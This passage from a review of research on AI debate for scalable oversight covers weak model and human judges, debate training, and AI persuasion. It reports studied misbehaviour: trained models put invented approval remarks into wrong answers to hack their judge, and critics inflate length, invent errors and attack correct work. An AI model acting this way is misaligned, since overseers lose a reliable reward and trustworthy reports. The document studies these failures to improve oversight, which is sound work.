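| Larger Qwen models, programming | 7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) | 14.3 (10.8 to 17.5) |
| gpt-oss, programming | 1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) | 1.1 (−1.1 to 3.1) |
| Smaller Qwen models, programming | 0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) |

The same three pairings benefit on either measure, so the gains are real. But the gain for the larger Qwen models is only about half as big when measured by plain accuracy. The intervals for the puzzles are also wide because there were only 120 puzzles.

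### What happens as the gap grows

Each of these pairings tests one gap in ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how a judge's chances change with the size of the gap. They had 13 models judge and debate in every combination, on 20 questions from each of four collections. Two of the collections involved a text hidden from the judge.

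They gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. If the judge's rating is J and the debaters' is D, the judge's chance of choosing the right answer is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

With equal ratings, the chance is one half. If the debaters' rating is 400 points higher, it is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

These ratings measure success at the game, so Engels and colleagues compared them with a rating of general ability based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They assumed that extra general ability doesn't help below some minimum level, and that above it performance improves steadily until the model can do no better at the task.

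One encouraging result for debate was that, on questions about common misconceptions, where nothing was hidden from the judge, more capable models were better at judging but no better at misleading the judge as debaters. This makes sense because both debaters were the same model, so a better liar faced a better opponent. The logic puzzles and hidden stories gave similar results. On yes-or-no questions with hidden Wikipedia articles, more capable models were not much better at either role.

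Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to predict how well a weaker system could oversee one rated 400 points higher in general ability. They allowed for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 90% chance each give an 81% chance overall. Even with the best number of steps, the predicted success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for their three other games: finding a secret enemy in a group, spotting a backdoor in computer code, and stopping a simulated AI from escaping. Success rates generally fell as the gap in ability grew.

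A judge who tosses a coin between two answers is right half the time, so a success rate of 51.7% in debate means that the judge has learned almost nothing. Debate looks far better than the other games only because a random player almost never wins those. The prediction is also uncertain. The general ratings of the 13 models ranged only from 1103 to 1377, so the largest testable gap was 274 points, and the figure for 400 assumes that the same trends continue beyond that.

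### Cooperation instead of debate

If a weak judge can't follow the dispute, the models might settle it between themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a protocol in which two models look for the premise or step on which they disagree. After each turn, a model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the exchange and answers the question. In the debates used for comparison, both models had to defend their first answers throughout.

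Jiang and colleagues used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The researchers took questions from three collections of expert-level multiple-choice problems and kept only those on which the two models in a pair had disagreed and one was right, which left 620 across the two pairs.

Two pairs, two judges and three collections make 12 conditions. The cooperative protocol beat debate in 10 of them, and in eight of those the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Debate won the other two, but neither win was significant. The cooperative protocol's average gain was 21.3 points with GLM and Kimi and 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude.

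The judges contributed very little to this result. The models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. So the protocol mostly measures how often the models correct each other. On the hardest collection, GPT-4o and Claude often agreed on the wrong answer, and the judges' accuracy fell to about 38%. They could have got 50% by choosing at random between the models' first answers.

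Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason in good faith, and say that both protocols are vulnerable if the models don't. But a judge who accepts nearly every answer the models agree on offers no protection against the collusion that zero-sum debate is meant to prevent. The cooperative protocol may be a good way to get answers from honest models, but this experiment provides little evidence about whether it can supervise dishonest ones.

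Judge ability mattered here too. When the researchers added GPT-4 as a stronger judge for GPT-4o and Claude, the weakest judge on each collection did 6.3 points better on average with the cooperative protocol, while the two stronger judges did about three points better with debate. This fits the idea that a judge needs a certain level of ability to benefit from debate.

### How the comparison decides the result

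Jiang and colleagues' averages show how much depends on what debate has to beat.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Choosing at random between the models' two answers | 50% |
| Double consultancy (no replies between the models) | 57.0% |
| Cooperative protocol | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the answer of the more accurate model | 64.6% |

The judge scored 30 points higher with debate than alone, but the debate had narrowed the options to two, one of which was always right, while the judge alone had to choose among all of them. Once the judge knows the two candidates, debate is no better than guessing between them, and about eight points worse than reading two separate explanations. Even the cooperative protocol does slightly worse than always trusting the more accurate model, although a supervisor may not know in advance which model that is.

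The mathematics problems that Elasky and his co-researchers added show a similar reversal. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, debate had a macro-F1 of 0.58, which was better than consultancy (0.54) but worse than showing the judge only the solution (0.63). The proposer's speeches probably persuaded the judge to accept wrong solutions, and the critic only partly corrected this.

To find out whether debate helps a judge, researchers have to compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with the accuracy of a judge who sees the same question and candidate answers but no arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* does this by recording each judge's accuracy before and after the debate, which also confirms that the judge didn't already know the answers.

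### From hidden texts to hard questions

When no text is hidden from the judge, debate keeps its advantage over consultancy with assigned answers but loses most of its large advantage over direct judging, which depended on the hidden text. The strongest evidence that some of that advantage survives comes from the three successful pairings of May 2026, where debate also scored 15 to 19 points of macro-F1 higher than a judge who saw only the solution. In those pairings, the critic was better at the task than the judge and wasn't trying to mislead it.

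Back-and-forth argument has contributed little in either setting. This may be because the debaters weren't trained to debate, or because the tasks didn't need more than one exchange. A wrong program fails on some particular input, and a wrong puzzle rule conflicts with one of the example grids, so a critic can often expose the error in one statement. Few of these tasks allow an argument so long that nobody can find its flaw.

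That is partly because of how researchers choose their questions. To measure a judge's accuracy, they need questions with known answers, which tend to be ones somebody has already been able to check. Even then the answer key may be wrong. While running debates on another set of programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found that some of the official tests didn't match the problem descriptions, and they had to correct them.

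Debate is meant for questions that have no answer key, such as whether a research plan is sound or a proposed policy will work. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics would help there too, by pointing out a hidden assumption or a flaw in an experiment, but they haven't tested this. It would also be harder to know whether the method was working. Researchers can run the code for a programming problem to find out whether a judge was right to believe the critic, but for a research plan they may have only another person's opinion.

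## Does training models to win make their answers more accurate?

Most experiments on debate since 2023 have used models not trained to debate. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and training could change the results in either direction. A model rewarded for winning debates may learn to give true answers because they are easier to defend. It may also learn judge hacking, winning the judge's approval through features of an argument that don't make the answer more correct. An untrained debater might use such a trick occasionally, but training makes it more common each time it works.

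Results from untrained debaters can't show whether debate works as a training method. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that rebuttals added almost nothing for models with no debate training, but leaves open whether rebuttals would be useful during training.

### One training step

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model through debate at Google DeepMind. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the rating that people do in RLHF. One training step works as follows:

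1. The model receives a mathematics problem. Acting as the proposer, it reasons privately and then writes a solution that ends in an answer.
2. The same model, with different instructions, acts as the critic. It sees the solution but not the private reasoning, and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model reads both and judges whether the proposer's answer is right. It does this eight times. If it sides with the proposer six times, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.
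4. Training adjusts the model so that solutions and critiques with higher rewards become more likely. The judge doesn't change.

To work out which statements led to the reward, the researchers choose one turn at random and have the model write several versions of it. They continue the debate from each version to a verdict and train only on that turn. If the turn is the critique, all the versions attack the same solution, so a critique that gets a higher reward probably did more to change the judge's verdict.

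The correct answers play no part in the reward. Kenton and colleagues used them only to measure what the model had learned.

In a post with the same title as their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that users would see only the proposer's first solution. The critic is there to make the training reward more accurate. The main measure of success is therefore how often the proposer is right after training, and the judge's accuracy matters only insofar as it improves that.

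### Two early attempts

Ansh Radhakrishnan described the first reported attempt in a 2023 progress update from Anthropic. He trained debaters based on Anthropic's Claude 2 on questions about stories the judge couldn't see. Earlier attempts at the company had failed partly because models ignored what their opponents said, so he had each debater write a single argument without seeing the other's.

The reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, which equals the logarithm of the odds it gave one answer over the other. If the judge gave one answer a 73% probability, the argument for that answer received a reward of about 1 and the argument against it received about −1.

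In Radhakrishnan's experiments, later versions of the trained debater beat earlier ones, but judges were not clearly more accurate when they read stronger debaters. Accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps in a run that also trained the judge on questions with known answers, so the judge's training may explain the gain. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, which suggests the debates were informative, but Radhakrishnan had little evidence that training the debaters made the debates more informative.

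The first reported gain from training debaters came a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Arnesen, Rein and Michael, at New York University, used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, for the debaters. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts and then left unchanged. At each turn, a debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued from both. The debater then learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in its side.

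The debaters' win rate against other versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training consultants the same way made them more persuasive but didn't make the judge more accurate. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with a single consultant.

Debaters and consultants also learned different habits. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start, while consultants quoted 70% fewer and mostly repeated themselves. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to a second judge, GPT-4o. Debaters that did well with the first judge also did well with the second (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. Consultants seem to have learned what worked on the first judge. The debaters' high correlation is better evidence against judge hacking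 than the 4-point gain, because tricks that depend on one model's weaknesses should often fail on another.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) improved the debaters' instructions instead of the models. They began with 35 written strategies, discarded the weaker half after each tournament, and had a model write variations on the rest. Strategies selected for winning did at least as well on new questions as strategies selected for helping the judge find the truth. The result is encouraging, but some tests used as few as three questions, and in one run the family of strategies based on deception finished with the highest rating.

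In all three studies, the debaters defended assigned answers. Training them could make debates more informative for the judge, but it couldn't show whether the model would choose better answers for itself, which the 2026 experiments tested.

### When a model trains against a judge alone

Kenton and colleagues used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model being trained, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that but could learn much more.

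The model was first trained without a critic. Its true accuracy started just under 66.7% and rose with the judge's reward to 72.6%. After that, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell, so anyone who could see only the reward would think the model was still improving.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% | Falls |
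| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% | Stays roughly level |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Stays roughly level |

One of the problems shows what the judge was accepting. During the day, a secretary receives nine letters in numerical order. Each new letter goes on top of the pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the letters that remain?

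Late in training, the model answered 128, but the correct total is 704. It counted the 2⁷ possible sets of the first seven letters that may remain, and assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and that the secretary types it first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are therefore k + 2 possible orders instead of one. The solution sounded confident and included invented remarks of approval from the judge and critic, and the real judge accepted the answer.

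Invented remarks of this kind appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judging also became less careful. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as training went on, although only the solutions had changed and the judge had not.

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth:

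MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.69, and the average reward, which is the share of answers accepted, is also 0.69. If the model learns to be more convincing and the judge now accepts 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones, the average reward rises to 0.92, while the coefficient falls to 0.29.

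### What the critic adds

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked about 2 points higher than without one, closing about 45% of the gap to the result with the answer key. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and did not collapse. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak. On tasks with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

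The 2-point gain is probably real, but it is less certain than the 99.9% chance the researchers calculate that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They also pooled four debate runs with different settings and compared them with three runs of the lone model and one run with the answer key.

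The debate runs also trained more slowly. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower training could delay hacking, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the debate runs reached an accuracy that the lone model never did, so they weren't just at an earlier point on the same learning curve. A lone model trained equally slowly would have been a useful comparison.

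Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better sped up hacking, and asking for short numbered steps lowered the peak and steepened the later decline.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a much weaker judge, the same model with no private reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its answer. This judge performed best when it saw a critique and the proposer's rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. Training with the weak judge and a rebuttal produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. Adding a rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. This may explain why experiments with untrained debaters found so little benefit from longer debates, since a judge that can already use the critique has less to gain from a reply.

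In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. It did so at first, but training rewarded correct answers more, and by the end it no longer followed the instruction and its accuracy reached about the usual peak. This shows that the reward can overcome an instruction to deceive, but not what would happen with a model that had learned to deceive for reasons of its own. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that two such models could collude to fool the judge, and they intend debate for training models that aren't yet so misaligned.

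### The critic can hack the judge too

These results depended on limiting each critique to 50 to 150 words. Without this limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge took length as a sign of quality. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

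The critics pointed out real gaps in the proposer's reasoning, but even with the word limit they also quibbled about the wording of problems and tried to persuade with bold type and emphatic language. With the weaker judge, they invented quotations and errors. A word limit restrains this behaviour but may also leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

An experiment published by another team in July 2026 shows what can happen without such a tight limit. The team trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on competition mathematics, with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. In the longer version of the game, the critic spoke twice and had the last word. The proposer's answers became more accurate, and more so than when it trained without a critic. But after about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much worse, mainly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The critic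 had learned to condemn every solution harshly. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked the solution in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

Answers could improve while the judge got worse because an inaccurate reward is still useful if it favours right answers over wrong ones on average. Suppose a harsh critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. The judge is wrong about most of the right answers, but still accepts them four times as often as wrong ones (20% against 5%), so training favours right answers. This stops working once the critic wins regardless of the answer, because the proposer then gains nothing by being right.

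The July experiment is weaker evidence than the one at Google DeepMind. It used one random seed, and the team spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the lone proposer. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, debate had no clear advantage. The model could also solve most of the problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team made the task harder by restricting the model's private reasoning.

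Debate reduced judge hacking in one experiment and came with more of it in the other. In both, a critic with enough room learned to win by overwhelming the judge, and the Google DeepMind researchers got their good result only after they had prevented this. They also used a more capable judge, and in their longer game the proposer spoke last. They didn't test these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

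### Does the critic need training at all?

In 2026 work for the research group Arcadia Alignment, Gould, Martin and colleagues tested whether debate needs an opponent that also improves, as in self-play. They imitated training by selecting among many samples, which let them strengthen each player separately.

For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, over 52,000 texts in all. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated how likely each solution was to be right. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score. If the 50 solutions are ranked from lowest score (1) to highest (50), the chance of keeping the solution ranked k is:

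(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ

With n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance of being chosen. With n = 10, the highest-scoring solution has an 18% chance, and the top five together have 65%. The critic instead favours the critiques that leave the judge least convinced. A larger n makes selection stronger, so it is used as a substitute for more training.

| Task | Proposer selected against the judge alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal |
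|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Accuracy falls as the score rises | Prevents the fall | Helps further |
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Helps | Helps |
| Proofs in Lean, a language that computers can check | Signs of judge hacking | Reduces it | Makes accuracy worse |

The results on programming and the puzzles are consistent with the Google DeepMind finding that an opponent limits judge hacking. Letting the proposer think at greater length didn't produce the same benefit on those two tasks, so the extra text alone doesn't explain why the critic helped. On the Lean proofs, extra thinking helped more than debate did.

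Strengthening the critic made no measurable difference on any of the tasks. A critic that had only been given instructions did about as well as one selected for its success with the judge. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved the results a great deal, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except in programming debates with a rebuttal.

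Gould and colleagues call this null result inconclusive. The effects they were looking for are small, and their estimates get noisier as selection gets stronger. The critics also couldn't reason privately, so they often raised several false objections before a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming questions, usually by finding an input on which the program gave the wrong output.

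One of these successes relied on a wrong calculation. The program was supposed to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The winning critique tested the smallest star with two arms, where the program gives 6, and claimed that the correct answer is 4. The judge was completely convinced, but the correct answer is 5. The first step always reaches a new point, and each attempt to reach the last point then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. An unsuccessful critique of the same program made a different mistake, got 6, and concluded that the program passed the test, so selection rewarded the critique whose error happened to support the correct verdict that the program was wrong.

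Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic, and they call training the two together essential. They give no figures for these runs, so this is weaker evidence than their main result.

Both findings could be right. Selection only picks among 50 solutions that the proposer might have written anyway, one question at a time, whereas training can push a model towards solutions it would almost never have written and teach it tricks that work on many questions. A proposer trained long enough against a fixed critic may learn what that critic misses, just as it does with a fixed judge. Gould and colleagues themselves suggest that a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer has learned to beat the ordinary one. To test this, researchers could run the same training twice,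 once with the critic fixed at its starting point and once with the critic learning.

### Honest proposers and dishonest critics

Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would make both debaters honest. But in the 2026 training experiments, the critic earns its reward only when the judge rejects the solution, so it loses if it admits that a correct solution is correct. In one version of its instructions, Google DeepMind told the critic to be truthful and confirm sound solutions. The critic often confirmed them early in training but hardly ever by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told to attack.

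Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, as long as the proposer's first answer ends up correct. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts. One of their results supports this view. With the weaker judge, they told the critic to mislead, and it kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as usual.

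This aim is narrower than the 2018 paper's, and it gives up some of the protection. If critics attack every solution, the judge learns nothing from the mere fact of an attack and has to work out which objections are sound. Kenton and colleagues found that this was the difficult part. Their critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they trained it with the correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too reluctant to change its mind.

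Their rules may have made the judge's task harder, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. If the critic exposed a mistake in one step, the answer might still be right, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out. Under the 2018 proposal, the debate would have narrowed to that one step, and the debater who was wrong about it would have lost.

Training showed no clear sign of the cycling between honest and dishonest play that Irving and colleagues had feared. When the Google DeepMind researchers set proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training against each other, each player improved against its opponents early on, then levelled off.

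All the 2026 experiments used tasks with known answers. On open-ended research or questions of judgement, a persuasive wrong answer may be much harder to tell from a right one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing such tasks with small models and using a stronger model that takes no part in training to estimate whether the answers are improving. That estimate would be unreliable if persuasive wrong answers also misled the stronger model.

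## Can human judges resist bias and persuasion?

People could check whether debate training improves answers on questions of judgement, but persuasive wrong answers might mislead them too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) say in *Confirmation Bias* that debate works only if truthful arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. Those who proposed debate hope that people judge well enough to give truthful arguments this advantage, perhaps after some training. Critics expect the judge's earlier beliefs and the debaters' rhetoric to decide many debates.

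Human judges in the experiments with hidden stories reached the right answer in up to 88% of debates. But those experiments couldn't settle this disagreement, because hardly anyone has a prior opinion about the plot of an old science fiction story.

### Asking judges before and after

Judges' prior beliefs also make results harder to interpret. Judges may have already known the answer, and on a question that most people get wrong, even 50% accuracy could be a large improvement. Researchers can account for this by asking each judge the same question before and after the debate.

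In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues used ten questions on each of ten scientific and technological topics. For the topic of supersonic aircraft, participants first said whether they believed anyone had built one that worked reliably. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s: that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. The second statement is false, but it appeals to people who think nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

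Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The study had 507 participants across all its conditions, and nobody judged more than one debate.

| Condition | Participants | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
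| Debate, judges with the right general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, judges with the wrong general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |

The overall gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Judges started below 50% accuracy, so some of the gain could have come from their becoming unsure and guessing. But those who changed their answers mostly moved to the right one. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it (11%). After consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, so judges were about as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Consultancy still raised their average confidence from 57 to 73.

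This is good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but weaker evidence that their verdicts would make a reliable training signal, because an accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is not clearly better than chance. Judges with the wrong general belief were still wrong more often than right, and neither group's gain was significant on its own. On a topic where most people hold the wrong belief, training on such verdicts could reward the false answer more often than the true one.

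The debaters also had no training in exploiting judges, so the experiment didn't test people against the most persuasive lies a model could learn to tell. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts checked them.

### Several judges instead of one

*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, asks whether pooling people's judgements, weighting them by confidence or letting people discuss them would reduce systematic error, meaning mistakes that many people share.

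Carro and colleagues tested all three ideas. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The groups' majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. Keeping only confident individual verdicts also improved accuracy. Among the individual judges and those who later joined a discussion, 61.3% of all post-debate verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75.

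Discussion didn't make judges more accurate. When groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Voting helps only if the judges are right more often than wrong. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is about 65% when p is 60% but 41% when p is 44%. In the study, groups in which most members held the wrong general belief were right 41.7% of the time after the debate. A larger jury with the same mistaken belief would therefore probably do worse.

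### Opposed beliefs about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements on a contentious subject, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on it and 34 who were sceptical of those views. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks.

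GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant, and had access to relevant sources. The consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer. Each session had three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

| Judges' views | Debate: right before and after | Consultancy: right before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |

Both groups improved by about seven points with debate. The figures in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, are instead differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. The first figure is large mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges worse. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept that answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. The 4.7-point difference for sceptical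 judges wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.2).

The results are encouraging, but they come from a weaker test of bias than the topic of COVID-19 suggests. Sceptical judges were right almost as often as mainstream ones before the debates, so their views on COVID-19 can't have misled them much about these particular claims. Firmly held beliefs were also harder to correct. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence but only a third of those with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the confident ones, though the difference from debate could easily be due to chance.

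### Models are poor stand-ins for people

Many debate experiments use a weaker model as the judge because human judges are slow and expensive. In the October 2026 study, model judges behaved quite differently from human judges on the same kind of debates.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
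| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Below 0.01 |

The larger models probably knew many of the answers from their training data, so they had less to learn from debate than people did. Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a false general belief, to imitate mistaken people. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, still far below the 44.4% that mistaken people reached.

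Telling a model to hold a belief may not have the same effect as the model actually holding it. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and they suspect that some models struggled to reconcile the two instructions. So a model that sticks to a false answer may be following its instructions rather than failing to understand the argument.

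Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judges imitate their human participants by giving the model each person's demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. These imitations judged up to 78.5% of debates correctly, compared with 70.1% for the people. They agreed with the people's verdicts 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did without those details (67.9%). Two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, so the imitations were little help in predicting which debates would mislead real people.

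Groups of models don't behave like groups of people either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, an outvoted copy usually kept its answer. But outvoted copies that had been assigned a true belief switched away from the right answer more often (25.8%) than those assigned a false belief switched to it (17.7%). Discussion did improve accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3%, in groups of seven judges drawn at random from five models. But those judges also had different assigned personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

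Experiments with model judges therefore can't show how debate would affect human judges, and a gain or loss with one model judge may not hold even for another. These experiments are still informative about training in which models do the judging, as in all the training experiments of 2026. Developers who plan to use human verdicts need to run experiments with human judges.

### Persuasion without an opponent

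*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems are now more persuasive than some of the best human debaters. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text message. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for changing people's minds.

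The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The debaters still persuaded less than the AI after coaching that let them practise against it and see what it would have written in their place. But they did as well as an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Without those limits, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54.

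The study compared how far people's opinions moved in separate conversations, each with only one persuader, so it was closer to consultancy than to debate. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent would argue the other side to the same judge, and the result would depend on whether the truth gave one of them an advantage. The study couldn't measure such an advantage on its main questions, because they asked whether people agreed with a policy, which has no right or wrong answer.

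The study by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests how a dishonest debater might win. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and people's sense that their partner had lied was only 0.05.

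An opponent could point out the false claims, but refuting a claim may take longer than making it. If a false claim takes 20 words and its refutation takes 60, an honest debater with the same word limit can answer only a third of what the liar says. A judge impressed by the number of claims might then side with the liar. Recursive debate reduces this danger by making the verdict depend on one disputed claim. Short turns should also help, because the AI's advantage disappeared at human speed and length. Nobody has yet tested these remedies with people judging debaters trained to persuade them.

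Among people who took part in a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading offers little protection in debate training, which uses the judge's verdict immediately.

Trust in an AI system can also bias a judge before a debate begins. Recchia and colleagues showed 106 people GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and told them the answers were right most of the time. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, people had become more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. When they found nothing to contradict an answer, they often took that as confirmation. They were right 73 to 74% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4 (75%).

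Debate presents two opposing answers, which makes it harder for a judge to defer to the model, but a judge who can guess which answer the model would normally give may still favour it. In a preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5, people who could chat with the model were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, no better than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. The researchers didn't test debates with several turns.

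### Designing for human error

Even if training and better instructions can't remove people's biases, debate might still work with rules that account for them. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes assuming that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, without assuming that anyone knows which ones.

Alice tries to convince the judge that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. The judge's decision depends on people's answers to simpler questions. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a share ε of all questions as unreliable, and he can replace people's answers to those questions with whatever he likes. If both players have unlimited computation, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any share of questions up to ε.

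Suppose the debaters could ask people 100 different questions, all equally likely, and ε is 2%. Bob can then replace two answers. Alice claims that a new drug is safer than an old one on most of seven side effects. For each side effect, people look at a table of trial results and say whether the new drug did better. Alice needs at least four "yes" answers.
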